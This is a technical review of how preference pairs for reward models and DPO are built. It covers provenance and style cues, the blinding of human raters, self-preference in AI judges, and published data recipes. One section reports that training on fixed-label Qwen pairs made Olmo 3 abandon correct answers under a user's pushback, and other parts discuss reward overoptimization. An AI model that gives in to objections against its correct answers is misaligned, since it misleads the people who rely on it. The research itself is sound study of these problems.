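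The reference judge is a weak point in this evidence. It was trained only on human stories, so its verdicts on the policy's later stories may be unreliable, and it gives those verdicts without reasoning, like the judges it favored. When Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the verdict-only side in 42, which is no clear preference. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so reasoning may not be the cause. The study does show that a ranking of judges on a fixed set of pairs can reverse once the policy starts to change.

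Peak Elo also rose with judge size. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached 1,488 with a verdict-only judge of its own size, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Larger judges may detect errors that smaller ones miss, or they may just imitate the reference judge more closely.

### A reward model trained to recognize generators

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the source of a response as the training signal. In the first stage of their method, POLAR, one model writes two continuations of a text and another model writes a third. The reward model learns to give the two continuations by the same model a higher similarity score than two by different models. The data came from 184 models and training checkpoints. In the second stage, the reward model learns from 150,000 sets of three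 responses that people ranked. When scoring a policy, POLAR always compares the policy's response with a reference response.

This worked well, although it seems likely to create a provenance cue. The researchers trained InternLM3-8B-Instruct with several reward models and averaged its scores on 20 benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| Imitating the reference responses directly | 56.4 |
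| Ordinary reward model, no reference | 59.7 |
| Reward model with a reference, without the first stage | 60.8 |
| POLAR-7B | 63.2 |

Learning to recognize generators therefore added 2.4 points. Resemblance to a strong model's output is evidently informative about quality, and here it was measured by comparison with a good response to the same prompt.

The results provide little evidence about how POLAR scores responses better than the reference. In the accuracy tests, the reference was the top-ranked response and POLAR had to choose between the second and third. In policy training, the references came from strong models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Examples in the paper also show how much a change of form can lower a score. For a question asking how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", a copy of the reference scored 0.7, a correct answer that first spelled out the word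 scored −6.5, and a wrong answer in the reference's wording scored −9.5. POLAR ranked the three correctly, but the harmless change of form lowered the score by 7.2 points. When the task was a witty summary of the novel *Dune*, a good summary unlike the reference scored −6.9, not far above the −7.7 for a near-copy with factual errors.

### Ways to restore coverage

| Remedy | What it adds | Does the provenance cue return? |
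|---|---|---|
| Fresh pairs from each new policy | Responses at the policy's current level | No, unless new responses compete with old ones |
| Same-generator pairs from several strong models | Higher quality and more styles | No |
| A few cross-generator bridge pairs | A common scale for different generators | Yes, if one generator usually wins |
| A reference response | An example of a good answer | Yes, as similarity to the reference's style |
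| A rubric | Explicit criteria | Only if a criterion describes style |

Collecting new pairs from the latest policy has the best direct support. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this with small models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. In each round, the latest policy wrote new pairs, a new reward model trained on them, and the policy trained again. Heavy optimization eventually drove true reward below zero with one round, but true reward stayed positive after four. Training on the pairs from all rounds worked best, largely because there were more of them. A sample of those pairs the size of a single round did only slightly better than the newest pairs alone. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

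Fresh pairs can only contain what the policy writes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warned that a reward model's errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing diverse alternatives. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, restarting from the original policy each round was the most robust choice, and policies that continued from a badly overoptimized version often failed to recover.

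Two cheaper methods avoid new labels but can't fill the gap. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* multiplies the loss on each old pair by

π_now(y+|x) · π_now(y−|x) / (π_old(y+|x) · π_old(y−|x)),

which is large if the current policy has become more likely to write both responses. With 0.09 excellent pairs in 50,000, there is usually nothing to weight up, and the error bound loosens as the largest weight grows. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts a reward model to the newest policy's unlabeled responses. This may help with unfamiliar style, but unlabeled responses don't show which of two excellent answers is better.

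Same-generator pairs from several strong models add quality the policy can't reach, without letting the source predict the label. In the medical experiment, Gemini's pairs alone did worse, which suggests keeping the policy's own pairs in the mix. Similarly, a judge trained on other generators' math answers helped the policy no more than an untrained judge did. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that reward models have succeeded with outside responses when trained on far more data, up to 20 million examples, which specialized fields such as medicine can rarely supply. A developer whose policy is already the strongest model available has no stronger generator to draw on, but can still use extended reasoning or repeated revision to produce better responses than the policy's ordinary ones.

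Same-generator pairs leave the scores of different generators on separate scales, as the theory of connectivity describes. Bridge pairs, which compare responses from different generators, fix this, but using only a few doesn't keep the source cue small. In the toy model, only the bridge pairs determine the source weight, and with enough training it ends up the same whether they make up 5% or 100% of the data. Bridge pairs should therefore include some with randomly assigned labels, where the two responses have been checked to be equal in quality, and some where the usually weaker generator wins. No published experiment appears to have varied the share of bridge pairs.

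References and rubrics help the evaluator catch errors it would otherwise miss. But a reference also carries its author's style, as POLAR's scores show, which is a particular risk if all the references come from one model. POLAR's second-stage data may also contain a source cue. According to the paper's main text, one model writes all three ranked responses, but the appendix describes adding a response from GPT-4o or another strong model to two existing ones.

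Style affects a rubric's scores less because a rubric scores only what its criteria mention. Some criteria do concern presentation, and in the medical data, about 2% of the changes made during refinement required a specific structure or format. Developers can find and delete such criteria because they are written in plain words, unlike the weights inside a reward model.

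## Studies of people who label without knowing the model

Blinding is meant to hide the source of each response in a pair from the labeler without changing the text. The obvious step is replacing the real model names with "Model A" and "Model B", but a labeler can learn the source in other ways. Suppose model B from the train example is a well-known chatbot.

| Clue | How it could give B away | Usual safeguard |
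|---|---|---|
| Name | The screen shows B's real name above its answer | Neutral labels until the labeler has chosen |
| Screen position | B's answer always appears on the left | Random order for each pair |
| Self-identification | B's answer mentions the company that made it | A filter for model and company names |
| House style | B's heading, bullets and offer of help look familiar | None, unless someone rewrites the text |

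Position matters even when the labeler doesn't know which model wrote which answer. Suppose model A's answer is better in 80% of pairs, but in one pair out of ten the labeler picks the left-hand answer without reading. With random order, A wins 77% of pairs, so the habit only adds noise. If A is always on the left, it wins 82%, so the habit biases the result toward A.

### Arena's rules for anonymous votes

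Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has collected blind votes from the public since 2023. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a keyword filter that drops conversations containing the name of a model or developer, such as Claude or OpenAI.

Under the current rules in Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names are revealed count toward the rankings, and the site draws two new models after every vote, even within the same chat. Visitors can also choose two models to compare by name. Arena excludes votes on these comparisons from the rankings but still collects them for research, so a developer who trains on Arena data should check which kind of vote it contains.

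The keyword filter has to look for every model's name, because models often misidentify themselves. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 38 of 102 models presented themselves as a different model on at least one prompt. The highest rate was 77%, for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. A voter who believes such a claim may judge the answer by the wrong model's reputation. Filtering for any name catches both true and false claims, but it also drops conversations that mention OpenAI for other reasons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company began applying its identity-leak and quality filters more consistently in January 2026. The rankings hardly changed, so leaks had probably not distorted them much.

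Developers can also test unreleased models under codenames. Each has its own label under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* policy, so regular visitors can learn what to expect from it without knowing who made it. Arena shares the conversations with the developer, who can use them to learn what voters like. The April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let developers choose a public model's system prompt, the standing instructions that can shape its style. The current version no longer mentions this option.

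Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one specific model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Voters in these battles favored the answer on the left. Even with names hidden, they also favored models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier turns. They may have recognized a familiar style or liked an answer that matched the conversation so far, and a model may also be better at continuing text written by a related model. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry model behind its rankings. This corrects the rankings but not the individual votes, so a reward model trained on those votes would need its own correction.

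### A professional annotation project

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how paid annotators labeled 40,476 pairs for Nvidia. Two of 17 models answered each prompt. Three to five annotators then rated the pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and wrote a short justification. They could search the internet but not use language models. That ban also protects the blinding, since an annotator who asks ChatGPT for advice may pass on its bias toward the style of its own model family.

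The average rating was −0.003, so annotators favored neither position overall. On the 8,857 programming pairs, the average was −0.128. This lean toward the first response is about six times the sampling error but small compared with the ratings' standard deviation of 1.9. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that it could come from the annotators' habits or from which models appeared first, in which case the ratings could be fair.

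Their main account of the procedure covers position but leaves out whether annotators saw the models' names. If every dataset paper included one sentence on names, order and self-identification, developers would know whether a model's reputation could have influenced the labels.

### What names do to people's ratings

Most experiments with human raters compare the labels "AI" and "human". In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 participants rated advice from people and from a language model, under labels that didn't always match the true author. The average quality rating was 3.60 under the AI label and 3.91 under the human label, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random rating under the human label would be higher than one under the AI label about 57% of the time. The difference between the model's advice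 and people's was about twice as large, with averages of 4.05 and 3.46.

*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) reports an effect in the same direction. Participants preferred the models' answers when they didn't know the source, and disclosing it weakened that preference. According to HSE University's *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?*, the questions were real ones from sites such as Stack Overflow, and the models included ChatGPT and Claude.

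In a smaller study, *The Last JITAI?* (2024), laypeople rated messages encouraging physical activity during heart rehabilitation, with and without knowing whether GPT-4, a health professional or another layperson had written them. GPT-4's average was 5.09 when raters knew the author and 4.85 when they didn't, a difference well within chance. Knowing the author raised the professionals' average from 4.75 to 5.45 and lowered the laypeople's from 4.2 to 3.44. Neither change was statistically significant, but together they would widen the gap between professionals and laypeople from about half a point to two points. Knowing who wrote a message may move its rating toward the author's reputation, good or bad.

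A general dislike of AI text hardly affects most preference data, because both responses come from models and the penalty cancels out. It could matter if a person wrote one of the two. When models wrote both, the risk is that raters think more highly of one model than of the other.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers told some users that a model was stronger than it was and others that it was weaker. The quality of what users produced with the model depended on its true capability, and the description had no significant effect. But users' evaluations of the model reflected their expectations more than its performance. A name might influence raters less when they compare two answers side by side, because they have more direct evidence than users evaluating a model they have worked with.

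A direct test would show human raters pairs of responses with the models' true names, no names or swapped names. It would need about 1,600 judgments in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point change in how often raters choose one model.

### Names and AI judges

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge their own and each other's text under true and false source labels. Gemini's preference for text labeled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51% when the labels were false. Claude's text received 60% of votes under its true name but 18% under Gemini's.

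Removing the names doesn't make AI judges impartial, though. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight judges rank answers to the same 200 medical questions with and without names. The bias toward a judge's own model was +1.240 on the study's rank measure with names hidden, and only 0.094 lower with names shown. A true name may add little to what the style already reveals, unlike a false name, which contradicts the style.

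The size of a family bias probably also depends on what the judge has to decide. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini-2.5-Flash pick which of two responses showed more of a trait, such as confidence or use of bold text. Some of the responses came from Gemini models, so they tested whether the annotator treated its own family differently. They found some effect, but not enough to change their comparison of model families. Deciding which response has more bold text leaves less room for favoritism than deciding which is better, so Gemini could still be more biased as a judge of quality.

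### How well people recognize a style

Blinding human raters also depends on whether they can recognize a model from its writing. Most of the evidence concerns telling AI text from human text. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters flagged advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5 as AI-written far more often than Reddit comments, but they also flagged about one human comment in five. They flagged GPT-4o more often than GPT-5, yet rated GPT-4o slightly higher on almost every dimension, so being recognizable didn't seem to lower its ratings much.

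Other raters did worse or were unsure. Those in *The Last JITAI?* chose among three possible authors and correctly attributed 30 of 72 GPT-4 messages, or 42%. They credited 37 to a health professional. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports interviews with five people who had compared scientific texts with versions improved by a language model. Most had guessed which version was the model's, without much certainty. The interviewees generally spoke negatively about such writing, although raters in the study tended to prefer the improved versions for clarity and excitement. A rater who dislikes AI writing in principle may therefore still choose it when the source is hidden.

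Practice with feedback helps people identify AI-generated text. Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found the AI text more readable in about 70% of pairs, but tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. This mistake was less common among participants who received feedback. Arena gives its voters similar feedback by revealing both models' names after every vote. Raters in an annotation project that never reveals the names have much less opportunity to learn which style belongs to which model.

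A preference rater has the harder task of telling one model from another. The information is there, since the classifiers trained by Sun and colleagues identified the right one of five chat models over 97% of the time. Some differences are also large enough for a person to notice. Findeis and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an experimental one that competed on Arena in 2025 and the one that Meta released. They measure a trait by its strength,

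strength = (2 · agreement − 1) · relevance,

where relevance is the share of pairs with a clear difference in the trait, and agreement is how often the response with more of the trait is also the target model's. The Arena version had a strength of 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italics and 0.95 for an enthusiastic tone. A strength of 0.97 means that it was the wordier one in at least 98.5% of the pairs with a clear difference. A voter who had seen its name a few times could probably pick it out. Arena now requires developers who want an early public score to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical.

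Raters get very different amounts of practice. Chiang and colleagues list 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users for Chatbot Arena, an average of fewer than three each, though some people vote far more. For HH-RLHF they list 338,704 conversations and 143 people, or about 2,400 each. Those raters had enough practice to learn a model's style, but one model wrote most of the responses, so recognizing it would rarely have helped them choose between two answers. The risk would be greatest if a small team of annotators compared the same two generators for months.

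If experience taught voters to recognize and reward the stronger model's style, that model's share of the votes should rise over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports data from 1,260,967 blind Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 percentage points a month, standard error 0.13). This is only indirect evidence about whether voters learn, because new voters kept arriving and different voters' favorites could cancel out.

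Voters did become harsher with experience. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% over the whole period, and the trend also held for individual voters. Combining blind comparisons from different years is therefore safer than combining verdicts on whether an answer is acceptable.

A developer can test the blinding by asking raters, after they have chosen, which model they think wrote each response. Raters may assume that the better answer came from the better model, and their guesses would then beat chance even if they recognized neither model's style. Pairs with equally good answers are therefore the most informative.

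### Fair labels that still predict the source

Even with perfect blinding, a reward model can learn source cues if one generator is better. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimate that a model drawn from Arena's battles in August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. If every vote behind that estimate was fair, any trait that all the newer models had and the older ones lacked, such as frequent use of headings, would still predict the winner in about 78% of such pairs. In the toy model, a reward model that couldn't detect quality would give the newer source a weight of ln(78/22) ≈ 1.27, even though no voter had favored headings.

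The choice of models to pair can weaken this cue. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on models of similar performance because those comparisons were the most uncertain. This also keeps win rates closer to 50%, so a response's source is less predictive of whether it wins. Arena now typically gives every public model an equal chance of being drawn, which should produce more lopsided match-ups. A developer can make the match-ups more even by selecting pairs from generators with similar win rates, though this reduces the contrast in quality.

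### Whether to hide style as well

Rewriting both responses in a neutral style before labeling, as in the protocol described earlier, would address style, the one clue that ordinary blinding leaves in place. This might be enough for human raters, who have not shown anything close to a classifier's ability to identify models. But a reward model can learn from traces that a person would never notice, so it can still pick up the source of a response in training even when the rater could not tell.

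How much is lost by removing style cues depends on whether raters like a style for good reasons. On 10,000 Arena conversations, Findeis and colleagues found that voters most rewarded structured formatting, with a strength of 0.17, followed by verbosity at 0.16 and factual correctness at 0.11. If every pair differed in formatting, 0.17 would mean that voters chose the more structured response 58.5% of the time. These are correlations, and they may arise because more capable models write longer and better organized answers.

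A second dataset, MultiPref, is more informative because experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labeled the same pairs. Each human group supplied two sets of labels.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

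Experts cared less about length and layout than non-experts did, but still more than four-fifths as much. We would expect a much larger gap if these features only misled people who couldn't judge the content. Experts may share the same superficial taste, but it is at least as likely that they partly reward useful detail and organization. A rewrite that strips all formatting would hide that detail and organization from them.

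Arena shows voters the original text and adjusts for style afterwards. When it controlled for length and markdown in August 2024, the ranking changed. A year later, it noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it went back to uncorrected scores for search while it studied the difference. The adjustment is easy to reverse because it leaves the votes and text unchanged. But like rewriting, correcting for length also removes credit for useful detail.

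A developer who can afford two rounds of labeling could have one group of raters compare the content of the neutral rewrites and another compare the presentation of the originals. For the train pair, the first group should choose A's correct answer. The second might prefer B's layout, and the developer could then decide how much layout should count. This works for questions whose answers are mainly factual. In a poem or a letter of condolence, tone is much of what raters judge, so they need to see the originals.

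## What published data recipes do

Same-generator pairs were common in early preference data, but most developers who publish their methods now mix sources. In Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF dataset, labelers talked to a model and chose between two answers, and one model wrote most of the responses. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta had annotators compare responses from two variants of its own model. Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2, so later pairs could come from improved versions of the model.

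UltraFeedback, also from 2023, collected responses from 17 models, and GPT-4 scored four responses per prompt. Developers usually pair the highest-scoring response with a random lower-scoring one. Wang, Zeng and colleagues consider UltraFeedback an improvement on HH-RLHF, whose responses came from a few relatively weak models, but they warn that GPT-4 is biased toward its own responses.

### Five recent recipes

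The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) adapted UltraFeedback's method for its Tülu 3 models. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2 updated the pool of generators, drew four of them for each prompt and had GPT-4o rate every response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including helpfulness and truthfulness. The response with the highest average rating became the preferred one.

Ai2's next major recipe, in *Olmo 3* (2025), used two methods to build most of the chat model's 260,000 preference pairs. In about half of the pairs, following experiments by Geng and colleagues, the chosen response is always Qwen3-32B's and the rejected one is always Qwen3-0.6B's. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

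In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after people, language models and earlier reward models had checked the labels. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses the pairs that Ai2 made for Olmo 3's reasoning version. In every pair, the preferred response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B.

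| Recipe | Generators | Same-generator pairs | Source of the label | Length or style control | Ablation of these choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Four per prompt from a pool | Not in the main pipeline | GPT-4o | Length-normalized DPO | Judge, DPO variant, on-policy text |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Two of 17 per prompt | No | Three to five people | None in the dataset description | None in the dataset description |
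| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Those in the public datasets | Depends on the dataset | People, language models, reward models | None on the text | Label checking |
| Olmo 3, chat version | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, or a pool | Not by design | Fixed for about half, GPT-4.1 for most others | Length difference of at most 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn pairs | Source of pairs, quality contrast |
| Instella-MoE | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B | No | Fixed | None described | None described |

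None of these developers set out to use same-generator pairs or to rewrite both responses into one style. Even the 19,444 pairs that *Tulu 3* calls on-policy pair a response from the policy with one from another model. Tülu 3 does include about 20,000 pairs in which the worse response was constructed to answer a version of the prompt with one constraint relaxed, much as in the earlier goldfish example.

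Published recipes give more attention to length. Without a length filter, the preferred response was at least 564 tokens longer in about a fifth of Olmo 3's fixed-label pairs. Limiting the difference to 100 tokens lowered scores on some math benchmarks after DPO, but Ai2's testers almost always preferred the shorter answers. The length-controlled model also did better after reinforcement learning.

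Another filter may have added a cue. For the reasoning version, Ai2 removed preferred responses that mentioned other model developers but left the rejected responses unfiltered. This probably helps stop the policy from calling itself Qwen. But a reward model trained on the same pairs could learn to penalize any mention of another developer.

### What the developers tested

*Olmo 3* has the most useful ablation, which trained one 7-billion-parameter model on different preference data.

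| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer pool of generators and newer GPT judge | 55.4 |
| Same, always including weak generators | 56.3 |
| Same, also rejecting the lowest-scored response | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B always preferred to Qwen3-0.6B | 57.6 |
| Fixed-label and GPT-judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Improving the generators and the judge didn't help at first. Ai2 suspects that nearly all the new generators were too good, so the two responses in a pair hardly differed in quality. Adding weak generators and using the worst response as the rejected one restored that difference.

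Combining the two kinds of pairs gave the best average, 2.8 points higher than the fixed-label pairs alone. Most of that gain came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, where the score rose by 17.4 points. Without that benchmark, the average gain is about one point.

Tülu 3 reports that including some of the policy's own responses worked better than using only other models' responses. Each of those pairs still had two generators, so this result supports using on-policy text but not same-generator pairs. Tülu 3 also uses a length-normalized form of DPO, which divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length. The normalized version's best setting averaged 57.3, compared with 55.2 for ordinary DPO. But the paper lists six settings for the normalized version, scoring from 46.8 to 57.3, and only one for ordinary DPO, so some of the advantage may come from tuning.

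Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of checking labels but not the choice of generators. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs barely improved their reward model, while adding checked pairs kept improving it. Reversing the labels of the 14 million discarded pairs and adding them back raised accuracy on *RM-Bench*'s hard comparisons from 86.5% to 93.5%. If some of the original labels had favored a particular generator, reversing them would also have weakened that cue, but the ablation can't separate this from the benefit of more correct labels.

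### Later tests of the fixed Qwen pair

Two studies from 2026 found problems with fixed-label pairs like those in Olmo 3. Curci and colleagues took the prompts from OLMo 2's preference data, generated new responses with several fixed pairs of models, and always labeled the larger model's response as preferred. On average, OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.8 points from the original data, which had many generators and an AI judge, but lost 0.1 points with the fixed pairs.

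Surface cues were strong in these pairs. Qwen3-32B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 81% of cases, while the preferred response in the original data was longer in only 55%. In two OLMo 2 pairs, the larger model's responses weren't usually longer, so removing length cues wouldn't be enough. For one such pair, a classifier given only the formatting of answers to grade-school math problems scored a random preferred response above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For another fixed pair, the figure was 100%.

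These results are hard to reconcile with Olmo 3's gain of 5.7 points from fixed-label pairs alone. The two studies differ in the size and earlier training of their policies, and in their prompts and benchmarks. Curci and colleagues also changed the generators and the labeling method together, so we can't tell from their main comparison which change made the results worse.

The second problem did not show up in Ai2's benchmarks. Blank and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then had a simulated user dispute its answers. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after. Training only on the fixed-label half of the data raised the rate to 35%, while training only on the GPT-judged half produced less than half the increase seen with the full dataset.

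The training data contained no obvious examples of giving in to objections. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. Blank and colleagues trace the behavior to the models that generated the responses. Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When they reversed the labels, so that the smaller model's response was always preferred, the trained policy gave in only 0.6% of the time.

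They then trained 15 policies on different pairs of generators. Let s₊ be how often the preferred generator gives in, and s₋ how often the rejected one does. The quantity

ln(s₊ / s₋)

explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained policies gave in. This is the log-ratio from the theory of source-fixed labels, applied to a behavior instead of a text. If one model writes both responses and the label is unrelated to this tendency, the ratio is one and its logarithm zero, so the theory predicts no such transfer.

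Filtering out up to 60,000 of the pairs most associated with the behavior had only a weak effect, so the signal seems to be spread thinly across the dataset. A developer reading the pairs one at a time would be unlikely to notice it.

### Why developers still mix sources

Mixed data is easier to reuse than a policy's own pairs, which become outdated as the policy improves. Lambert describes contracts for human labels that run for about six weeks, with data arriving in weekly batches. A dataset written by outside models isn't tied to one policy, so other developers can use it, as Instella-MoE's developers did with Ai2's Qwen pairs. It can still become outdated, though. Ai2's mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and by 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. *Tulu 3* suggests that most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than the larger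 policy.

Mixing generators also increases quality contrast, as Olmo 3's ablation shows, and broadens coverage. HelpSteer3-Preference includes responses from small models, such as the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and much larger ones, such as the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4. Nvidia used only models whose terms allow commercial use of their output, which limits that range.

Ai2 used a single pair of Qwen models to generate preference data for Olmo 3's reasoning version, partly because few other models made their full reasoning text public.

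### Cost per usable pair

A simple way to compare costs is to count the responses and labels needed for each pair that ends up in the training set.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports filtering rates for human-labeled pairs. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers dropped 10% of pairs because the judgments disagreed too much, then 22% of the remainder because the average judgment was close to a tie. About 70% of pairs survived, so each usable pair required an average of 2.8 responses and between 4.3 and 7.1 human judgments.

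| Method | Responses per usable pair | Labels per usable pair |
|---|---|---|
| Existing public pairs, as in Skywork-Reward-V2 | No new ones | About 0.004 human annotations, plus model labels |
| Fixed pair of models, as in Olmo 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Two responses judged by people | 2.8 | 4.3–7.1 human judgments |
| Tülu 3's main pipeline | 4 | 16 ratings by GPT-4o |
| Best and worst of five from one generator | 5 | 5 reward-model scores |
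| Train example, one answer each from A and B | 4 | 4 answer checks |
| Train example, two answers from A | 6.3 | 6.3 answer checks |

The first row assumes that Skywork's annotators kept up their reported 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for nine months. The last two rows include only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, which make up 50% of A–B pairs and 32% of A–A pairs, so using one generator takes more than 1.5 times as many responses in these rows. The other model-labeled rows assume that no pairs are filtered out.

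If the compute needed to generate a response is proportional to the model's size and all responses are equally long, one response from Qwen3-32B and one from Qwen3-0.6B together take 32.6 units, where one unit is the compute for a response from a 1-billion-parameter model. Five responses from a 7-billion-parameter policy take nearly the same amount, 35 units, while five from Qwen3-32B take 160. Saving compute is therefore a weak reason for a developer with a small policy to avoid using that policy's responses. Reusing one dataset for several policies saves more, since on-policy pairs have to be generated again for each policy.

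Human judgments probably cost far more than the text. Liu, Zeng and colleagues estimate $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair. At that price per judgment, a usable pair would cost about $0.40 to $5. Same-generator pairs would probably cost more, because two samples from one model are more often close in quality. If the share of near-ties rose from 22% to 44%, each usable pair would need 6 to 10 judgments.

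Tülu 3 expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by making more pairs from the same four responses per prompt, but average performance stayed about the same. Counting every possible pair would therefore make the four-response method look more efficient than it is.

### What adoption can't show

A model's success is weak evidence for any single part of its recipe. Two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 trained on the same 26 million pairs, but on *RM-Bench*'s hard comparisons, the one based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.5% and the one based on Qwen3-8B scored 70.1%. The data therefore can't explain the 16-point difference.

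A bad result can mislead in the same way. DPO on Ai2's pairs at first made Instella-MoE less accurate. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The developers didn't see this drop with a dense model, and they eliminated it by turning off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the experts. Someone who saw only the first run might have blamed the fixed labels.

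Developers also choose recipes based on what they measure. Ai2 picked its final Olmo 3 models using benchmark scores, response length and informal testing. These checks did not show how much more readily the chat model gave in to a user's objections.

The published recipes also come from a limited group, because most leading laboratories don't disclose their preference data. Open models generally trail the strongest closed ones, and Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has released both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI labels used to train the latest models is also unknown. Wang, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, but that doesn't show whether those specialists compare responses from one model or from several.
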